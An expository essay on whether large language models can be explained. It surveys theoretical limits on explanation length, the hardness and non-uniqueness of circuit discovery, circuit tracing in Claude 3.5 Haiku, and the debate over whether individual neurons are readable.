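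Giving up any one of the four conditions removes the conflict. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Suzuki and Wang describe an AI that replies "I am an AI" to every question. It has a faithful one-line explanation but is useless. An AI whose task is to repeat the prompt performs perfectly and is just as easy to explain, but only because the task is trivial. The code and weights of a good chatbot are a faithful explanation of it, but nobody could read them. For most purposes, Suzuki and Wang recommend the remaining option, which is to give up complete faithfulness.

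The argument is based on length because there is no agreed mathematical definition of interpretability. It requires only that an interpretable explanation be short, so if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either. A person reading nonfiction day and night for a year, at about 238 words a minute, would read about 4 billion bits. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

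A million copies of "01" make a long text that anyone can understand. Suzuki and Wang answer this apparent counterexample by arguing that regular text always has a short equivalent, which the theorem also rules out. Their answer does not cover a telephone directory, which is long and hard to compress very far, but easy to understand because people know how it is organised and need only one line at a time. An explanation that people can consult in the same way might be useful at almost any length, so shortness is not quite the necessary condition that the argument requires.

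### What the numbers come to

The weights of a model with ten billion 16-bit parameters take up 160 billion bits. At seven bits per character and 3,000 characters per page, that is about 7.6 million pages, or 40 years of reading without sleep. Suzuki and Wang give similar figures in an appendix. Even a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, has 28 billion bits.

The size of the file is only an upper limit on the model's complexity, because the weights and the code that runs them are one program that computes the model, and there may be a shorter one. To rule out a short explanation, we would need a lower limit, which a parameter count cannot provide.

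The inequality does provide a lower limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a good reply to the tenant has a complexity of 6,000 bits given her prompt, and that the model's log-loss on this reply is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must satisfy

$$7|e| + 2\log_2(7|e|+1) \ge 6000 - 2000 = 4000$$

and about 570 characters are enough. The tenant could read that in half a minute.

The constant weakens the requirement further. Its size depends largely on the interpreter, and in the published proof it is negative, with a magnitude at least three times the interpreter's length. Even if that length were counted only once, a 4,000-bit interpreter, or about 570 characters of code, would cancel the requirement. A program that could read an explanation in English and turn it into probabilities would be far longer. Human readers also bring a great deal of knowledge. "The model recites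 Hamlet's soliloquy" is a short explanation because the reader already knows the soliloquy or can look it up. The constant stops mattering for a sufficiently complex task, but a single chatbot reply is not complex enough.

### From one reply to a million

Different figures would not change the local result much. A program can produce any reply by storing its text and printing it, so $C(y\mid x)$ is at most the length of the reply plus a constant. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation of the model's behaviour on one prompt to be much longer than the reply.

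Often it requires less. Suppose a model has to predict 6,000 tosses of a fair coin. The results have a complexity of about 6,000 bits, and the best possible log-loss is also 6,000 bits, so the inequality sets no minimum length for an explanation. This is correct, because "every toss is fifty-fifty" explains the model completely. An explanation has to be long only if the complexity of the outputs is well above the log-loss.

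Suzuki and Wang prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. Their example is an environment with one prompt and one correct answer, a fixed random string. A model that always gives the string has a log-loss of zero, so any completely faithful explanation has to contain the string. The example is valid, but it is nothing like a conversation, and it does not show whether the difference is large for a chatbot.

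Suzuki and Wang say that their result extends to global explanations, because a global explanation must be at least about as long as the longest local one. That minimum is still only about the length of a reply, though a global explanation ought to face a stricter requirement. Their version for averages also gives a small minimum, because the average of many small minimums is small.

Pooling the prompts gives a better result. One can treat $N$ prompts as a single long input and the $N$ replies as a single long output. The log-losses then add up, while one global explanation serves for the whole batch:

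$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log Q(y_i\mid x_i) + L|e| + 2\log(L|e|+1) \;\ge\; C(y_1,\dots,y_N\mid x_1,\dots,x_N) + c'$$

Here $c'$ is another constant. If a million replies had 6,000 bits of complexity each and nothing in common, and the log-loss stayed at 2,000 bits per reply, the explanation would have to be about 4 billion bits long, or 190,000 pages. That length would justify the claim that a full explanation is out of reach.

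The replies follow the same grammar and apply the same tenancy law, so the shortest program for the whole batch may be far shorter than a million separate programs combined. The required length also cannot keep growing by 4,000 bits per prompt. At that rate, it would exceed 160 billion bits after 40 million prompts, but a completely faithful account never needs to be longer than that, because the model's weights are such an account and take up 160 billion bits.

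Pooling works best for facts that nobody could derive from one another. Suppose a model reliably gives the birth dates of a million obscure people born over a century. Each date carries about 15 bits of information that the name hardly reveals, so any completely faithful account of the model must contain roughly 15 million bits, or more than 700 pages. This is a real lower limit, and large chatbots can give far more than a million facts. But if the model worked by simply storing the dates, an explanation that said so and listed them would be easy to understand despite its length, like a telephone directory.

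Whether a short explanation can be completely faithful depends mainly on how much a chatbot has learned besides such facts, and how far anyone could compress that other knowledge. The appendix on file sizes gives only an upper limit, and the random string is a special case, so neither is enough to settle this.

Direct calculation will not answer it either. Suzuki and Wang accept that the complexity in their theorem is practically impossible to compute. If somebody wrote a short program that conversed as well as a large language model, the complexity would turn out to have been small and the quadrilemma would disappear. They consider this unlikely, because nobody could generate good text before large language models arrived. That is reasonable evidence, although it comes from the failure of a search and forms no part of the proof. (Even if a short account exists, finding it may be hopeless,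 but that is a different problem.)

### Accounts that are nearly right

Suzuki and Wang consider only explanations with no error and leave nearly faithful ones to future work. But their inequality applies to every model, and an approximate explanation that gives probabilities is itself a model. If it predicts good replies about as well as the original, its minimum length is almost the same. For example, if an approximate explanation gives every token a probability within 1% of the true value, the log-loss over a 500-token reply rises by at most about 7 bits, which lowers the minimum length by one character.

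Rounding the probabilities therefore makes the explanation almost no shorter, but leaving out parts of the model's behaviour can shorten it a lot. An explanation that predicts only whether the reply begins with "Yes" or "No" has to cover one bit per prompt, however long the rest of the reply is. Suzuki and Wang likewise suggest explaining only the behaviour that matters for an application, or replacing the model with a simpler one and accepting worse performance.

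Few people want more than this. Neither the tenant asking about her scuff marks nor a housing charity checking the chatbot's advice on deposits needs the exact probability of every comma. An account of when the chatbot says "yes" to deposit questions might still be long, but nobody has proved that it must be.

### Are readable rules always too weak?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reaches a stronger conclusion about large language models (LLMs) with hardly any mathematics. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

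1. Assume that an LLM can be fully explained.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules completely describes its behaviour on all inputs.
3. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems have proved strictly weaker than LLMs.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything that the LLM can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

Expert systems, the leading form of symbolic AI in the 1980s, used IF-THEN rules that engineers wrote from interviews with specialists. The systems succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. Cheng explains the failure with a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "we know more than we can tell".

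The argument uses "expert system" inconsistently. In step 3 it means any possible set of readable rules, but in step 4 it means the systems that people actually built. The failure of those systems is good evidence that specialists cannot dictate everything they know to an engineer, but much weaker evidence about rules that researchers might one day extract from a trained network, because nobody would have to dictate those.

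An LLM's code and weights are also a finite set of exact rules that matches its behaviour on every input. These rules are unreadable only because there are so many of them. The argument therefore depends on length after all, but it includes no estimate of how long the shortest adequate set of rules would be.

Cheng tries to avoid this by arguing that the obstacle is structural. The main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng first concedes that a thick enough manual could "in theory" list every case, but then argues that continuous mutual dependence makes such knowledge impossible to write down even in principle. Only the concession applies to an LLM, because an LLM calculates with numbers of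 limited precision, not continuous quantities. Mutual dependence also doesn't rule out a short description. For example, Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, even though it describes planets that all pull on one another at the same time.

Even if the proof worked, it would show only that some of an LLM's abilities go beyond any readable set of rules. Cheng draws the much stronger conclusion that the valuable abilities and the unexplainable ones are the same. But a chatbot that correctly adds up a tenant's unpaid rent does something valuable, and the rules of addition describe its answers completely.

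## Whether a model's mechanism can be found and is unique

A behaviour may have a short explanation that nobody can find. Researchers who want to know why a chatbot says "yes" to deposit questions have to look for the circuit, the part of the network that produces the behaviour, and the search may take too long to be practical. They may also find one circuit and later discover another that explains the behaviour equally well. These problems are separate, because a behaviour may have only one circuit that is too hard to find, or many that are easy to find.

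### Circuits in a network of six units

Hadad, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network that a reader can check by hand. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and six units:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | 0 |

XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its units are 1, and 0 otherwise. Units 2 and 3 always cancel out, as do units 4 and 5, so the output always equals $b$.

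A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when researchers set every other unit to zero. Unit 1 is sufficient by itself. Units 2 and 4 are sufficient together, because $a$ and ($a$ XOR $b$) combine to give $b$. Of the 64 possible sets of units, 16 are sufficient.

A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Unit 1 alone is minimal, and so is the pair of units 2 and 4, since neither works alone. Units 1, 2 and 3 together are also sufficient, but they are not minimal because unit 1 works alone. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a researcher who removed units only one at a time would stop there and miss the smaller circuit.

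This tiny network has five minimal circuits: unit 1, and the four pairs that combine unit 2 or 3 with unit 4 or 5. Of the five, only unit 1 is the smallest.

### How hard the search is

Anyone can try all 64 sets of units in a six-unit network, but a network of 300 units has about $2\times10^{90}$ sets, so researchers would need a faster method than trying each one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined many versions of this search and found that most probably have no such method.

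Their results use some terms from computer science. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$, rather than like $2^n$. NP is the class of problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists think none exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

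| What the researcher wants | For one input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| A minimal sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
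| A minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Fast | Open |

The first two entries in the top row differ because of how hard it is to check a proposed circuit. A researcher can check it on one input by running it once, but if it has to match the model on every input, even checking it may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits looked faithful on a set of test prompts and then failed on others.

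Finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and when the circuit itself must be tiny. Accepting a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't help much, because under the usual assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to it in percentage terms as the researcher likes. This holds even if the algorithm is allowed to fail occasionally.

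Researchers can, however, quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it. They list the neurons in any order and switch them off from the end of the list. The output is right when all the neurons are on and, presumably, wrong when all are off, so at some point switching off one more neuron must make the output wrong. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons. In the toy network, this could return units 1 to 5, with unit 5 as the one whose removal breaks the circuit, even though unit 1 alone would have been enough. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which tests components one at a time and removes each one if the effect is small, is well suited to finding such circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems.

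These results concern worst cases. If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can work on every network, including ones designed to be hard. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but read the experiments so far as evidence against it. The NP-complete versions also translate into SAT, a type of logic problem that good software can often solve even when it is large.

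The proofs cover only multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each layer feeds the next. Transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, contain perceptrons and other components, so the results are relevant to a neuron-by-neuron search in a chatbot but don't cover every kind of search. Adolfi and colleagues also leave open whether the task would be easier if the circuit only had to approximate the model's output.

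In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose running time grows more slowly than that, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. The NP-hardness results for circuits never depended on the hypothesis. The results about shallow networks and tiny circuits are less secure, because they assume that two classes of problem, FPT and W[1], are different, and the hypothesis implied a strong form of that assumption, as Demaine's *Lecture 14* (2014) explains. Nobody has refuted the assumption, but an important argument for it no longer holds.

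The refutation will not speed up any actual search for circuits. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

### Many explanations of one logic gate

A faster search would not help if it found thousands of equally good circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens in networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. When they ran every possible circuit in isolation, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

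Finding a circuit shows only where in a network a computation happens. To explain how the computation works, Méloux and colleagues tried to match each neuron in a circuit to a logic gate such as AND or OR. The 85 circuits allowed an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. XOR can itself be computed in different ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues also started with two candidate methods and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 places that passed their test perfectly, including some for each method.

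Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because each task then had less spare capacity. Chatbots learn an enormous number of tasks, so we might hope that they have fewer rival explanations than a toy network of the same size would. But the reduction levelled off after four gates.

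Different circuits in a real language model can also perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a standard task called indirect object identification. Given a text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each gave the right name the higher probability every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, 4.1% of all the connections in either.

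That search penalised overlap, so the low figure is not surprising. However, when Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times from random starting points without the penalty, only 20 of the 6,560 connections found in at least one circuit appeared in all 20 circuits. They conclude that a circuit is "one valid realisation among many".

Their mathematical argument for this makes me doubt that all of the circuits should be called mechanisms. It relies on the model having so many subsets of connections that some are bound to add up to nearly the same result. If so, a thorough search may find a subset that is sufficient for the task in isolation, even though the intact model doesn't rely on it much.

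### Would two analysts agree?

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for different circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how often competent analysts would disagree without trying to. The question was motivated by the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again indirect object identification.

An analyst looking for a circuit has to make many choices, such as how to score the connections, what to replace the removed ones with, how to measure success and how much loss of performance to accept. Mahale combined options already available in published software and fixed the plan in advance. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Fewer than half of these (7,561) produced a circuit that met the required standard. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement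 of whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or widely distributed.

Two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour was distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

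Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and one description is unlikely to suit all of them. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, so two analysts who had agreed on the size beforehand would still contradict each other about a quarter of the time. The figure was 42.3% for random sets of connections of the same sizes, which shows that the discovered circuits do carry information about the model. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced the overall disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%. Since that was the most influential setting, no single choice explains all of it.

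These results come from one small, old model and one task. Mahale has planned a second study on another model, and the numbers could rise or fall.

### Different circuits, same computation

The strongest reply is that the analysts may be describing much the same mechanism, even if their descriptions include different parts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for something like this in five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. The researchers varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits.

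Average overlap between the circuits ranged from about 37% in the largest model to 79% in the smallest, and circuits for words of similar frequency were slightly more alike. Makou and colleagues call these differences "phantom specialization" because connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare words helped almost as much with common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

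Mahale concludes that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable. If they carried out the same computation, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Mahale measured this agreement and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

I find this less decisive than it looks. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across circuit sizes. With two names to choose from, 51% is close to chance, and circuits at that level would agree only by chance whether or not working circuits share a mechanism. The larger circuits are harder to dismiss, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even where accuracy was high. But at 95% accuracy, kappa depends on the few remaining mistakes, and two damaged copies of one mechanism could easily make different mistakes.

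The studies also used different extraction methods. Makou and colleagues used one method with fixed settings, and in all but the smallest model each circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. They rejected the family of methods that Mahale used because, in most of their models, it produced circuits that recovered only 2% to 15% of that accuracy. Some of the disagreement that Mahale measured may therefore come from the extraction methods rather than the model. Finding two different circuits doesn't show whether a model has one mechanism or two, so researchers need to test whether one circuit can perform the other's function.

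Makou and colleagues did not examine circuits built from learned features, the kind that companies now trace in production models. Whether those circuits are any more unique is an open question.

### How many neurons a demonstration needs

Non-uniqueness can also appear inside a single circuit. The interpretability company Goodfire asked a large model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried similar experiments on three smaller models to find out how much of such a group is necessary.

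One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activity with the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is. Among the questions each model could answer, this changed the preferred answer to the intermediate step (for example, from Scar to Simba) in 10 of 11 cases for two of the models and 8 of 10 for the third. Overwriting 12 random neurons never caused this change.

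Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons were usually enough to change the model's answer, and sometimes one was. Among the cases where all twelve together changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 cases. This happened mostly when the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the data. These are pilot results, with at most 11 questions per model.

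Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how calling neurons "responsible" for an answer can mislead. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. However, replacing the selected neurons' activity with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

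### Making circuits more stable

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to remove the instability instead of measuring it. They run a circuit search many times on random selections of the example inputs. They keep the components that almost always appear, discard those that almost never do and make no claim about the rest. They can guarantee, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that their decisions to keep or discard components would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples. On GPT-2, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

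The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not the analyst's other choices, which were Mahale's main concern. A different search method could produce another circuit that is just as stable.

### If the tenant wants one reason

Suppose researchers found two circuits in the tenant's chatbot that shared almost no connections, and each was enough to produce the "yes". If both carried the information that she had left scuff marks, the difference between them wouldn't matter to her, because she asked for the reason behind the answer and it would be the scuff marks in either case.

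If one circuit responded to the scuff marks and the other to the word "keep", each would support a true statement about the model, but neither statement would give *the* reason for its answer. The model might still answer "yes" if only the scuff marks were removed from her message, or if only "keep" were changed to "withhold", because the other circuit would still be there. An honest explanation would include both. A company that wanted to look good could mention only the scuff marks, and a test of whether that circuit was sufficient would not expose the omission. As a safeguard, Mahale proposes requiring whoever files such an explanation to declare the range of defensible methods and report what share of them gives the same statement.

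For a given prompt, the network still carries out one definite series of operations to reach its probabilities. Rival circuits appear only when researchers try to leave most of those operations out. In the toy network, all six units are running, so it makes little sense to ask whether the output "really" comes from unit 1 or from units 2 and 4. A full explanation would also have to describe the redundancy, which might make it longer but not impossible.

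For some purposes, the explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If the tenant's adviser only wants to know which facts would change the chatbot's answer, any circuit that predicts this correctly is enough, though changing the message and asking again a few times would be even easier.

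## How much of a model researchers can now read

Researchers have worked out how large models produce some of their answers, despite slow searches and rival circuits. The first reason for optimism is that anyone with a model's weights can switch off any neuron and rerun the same prompt as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

Results have also improved quickly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls starting a project at OpenAI that in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, believes most neurons in today's models are readable. Other researchers think this claim is too strong, partly because someone can read a model's neurons without understanding the model.

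### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A neuron outputs one number, and researchers say it fires when that number is large. They first hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, which anyone could identify by collecting the inputs that made the neuron fire. This worked for some neurons in image models, but others were hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

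Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Suppose a model has only two neurons but needs to keep track of three features:

| The text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mentions a landlord | 1 | 0 |
| is in Korean | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| describes a chess game | −0.5 | −0.87 |

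To test for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. A text about a landlord scores 1 for "landlord" and −0.5 for each of the other features. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes these errors. When two features occur together, though, both signals are half as strong as they should be. A Korean text about a landlord scores only 0.5 for "landlord" and 0.5 for "Korean". The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and most features are rare. But neuron 1 reacts to all three subjects, so a researcher who looked at it alone would learn very little.

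Large networks have far more room for this. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

If superposition is the problem, researchers first have to recover the features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the neurons' activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features matched recognisable concepts, but the rewriting lost a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

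### From Dallas to Austin

Finding features gives researchers terms for describing a model, but they still need to know how the features produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step method that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model.

1. The researchers train a replacement for part of the model. A transformer's layers contain attention, which moves information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each token. A second network learns to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs from features, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, and about a hundred are typically active at any one token.
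2. They patch the replacement for a single prompt. They record where its results differ from the original's and add the differences back as corrections. They also copy the original's attention patterns instead of computing new ones. The patched version then gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They draw a graph of everything active on that prompt. A connection's strength is the activity $a_s$ of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a weight $w_{s\to t}$. Because of the patching, the total input to a feature is just the sum of its incoming connections, $h_t=\sum_s a_s w_{s\to t}$, as in the model that adds up house prices.
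4. They prune the graph, which may have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the points and about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections are often left, and people group and label them by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, strengthen or suppress some of the features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

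The best-known result is in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku continued with "Austin". The model might simply have memorised that the two cities go together. The graph showed something more interesting, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital, and these two groups together raised the probability of "Austin". (It also showed a weaker shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.)

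The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced the capital of California. A user could also understand this kind of explanation in one sentence. Other case studies in the paper covered rhyming and mental arithmetic, where the traced method differed from the one the model described when asked.

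This falls short of a full explanation. Without the patches, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The figure would be higher on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues left out the easiest tokens. However, a full explanation has to get all the probabilities right on every prompt. The patched version gets them right on a single prompt, but only because the researchers added whatever was missing. Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original. Their interventions generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations, though this agreement does not show that a circuit is the only one that fits the results.

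The method has a larger gap in how it handles attention. It tracks what information moves between tokens but cannot explain why the model moved it. In one test, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no role in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly by influencing where the model attended, an effect the graph leaves out.

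The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published cases are therefore selected successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic said at the time that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The tenant's question about her deposit is longer and has no neat intermediate step like Texas.

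### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Circuit tracing involves a great deal of work to replace neurons with features. Cammarata argues that this work was mostly unnecessary because researchers had misread the neurons. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that the cat-and-car neuron, for example, detected a V shape that cat faces and cars have in common.

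Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. The original's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, each neuron in the smaller versions should have represented more unrelated things. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in this network, which is an image classifier rather than a generative model.

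For language models, the essay offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the audit counted these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

Much depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but enough of them could relate almost anything to anything else, so a better test would not depend on anyone's sense of what is related. Cammarata says the percentages are only a broad indication and shift with the chosen thresholds, especially for weak activity.

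### Testing the descriptions

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, provided such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each neuron in plain English. A second model then used the descriptions to make predictions.

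Given a description, the second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made the neuron fire. It could also write new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only sounded plausible would be unlikely to pass either test.

Random text is an easy comparison, though. Suppose a neuron fires in one in every 1,000 passages, and predictions based on its description are wrong 5% of the time, both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among a million passages, the predictions would correctly identify 950 of the 1,000 where the neuron fires, but would also include 49,950 where it doesn't.

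In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted token-by-token values that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired, and only for strong activity. Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activity matters little. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen sub-networks, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. That is modest, but if the original loss were two bits per token, it would add 29 bits over a 500-token reply, about four times the increase from getting every token's probability wrong by 1%. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

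*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token, so anyone trying to follow one of its answers has more to read.

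Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it raises the probability of the word "John". Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron would seem polysemantic. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons are generally related to the fact.

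Other methods skip individual neurons. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary English. The trained model could recover information that further training had put into the other model and that did not appear in the prompt. Its answers are much more convenient than a graph with tens of thousands of connections. But they come from a second network that nobody fully understands, and it could produce a fluent description that the activity does not support, so researchers also need to check them by experiment.

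### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Researchers were sharply divided in their replies to Cammarata. Some called the essay historic. Newsroom America reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

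Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% may both be about right, because they measure different things. A researcher can know what makes each neuron fire without being able to explain what the model does, just as someone can know every word in a contract without being able to say what it commits them to.

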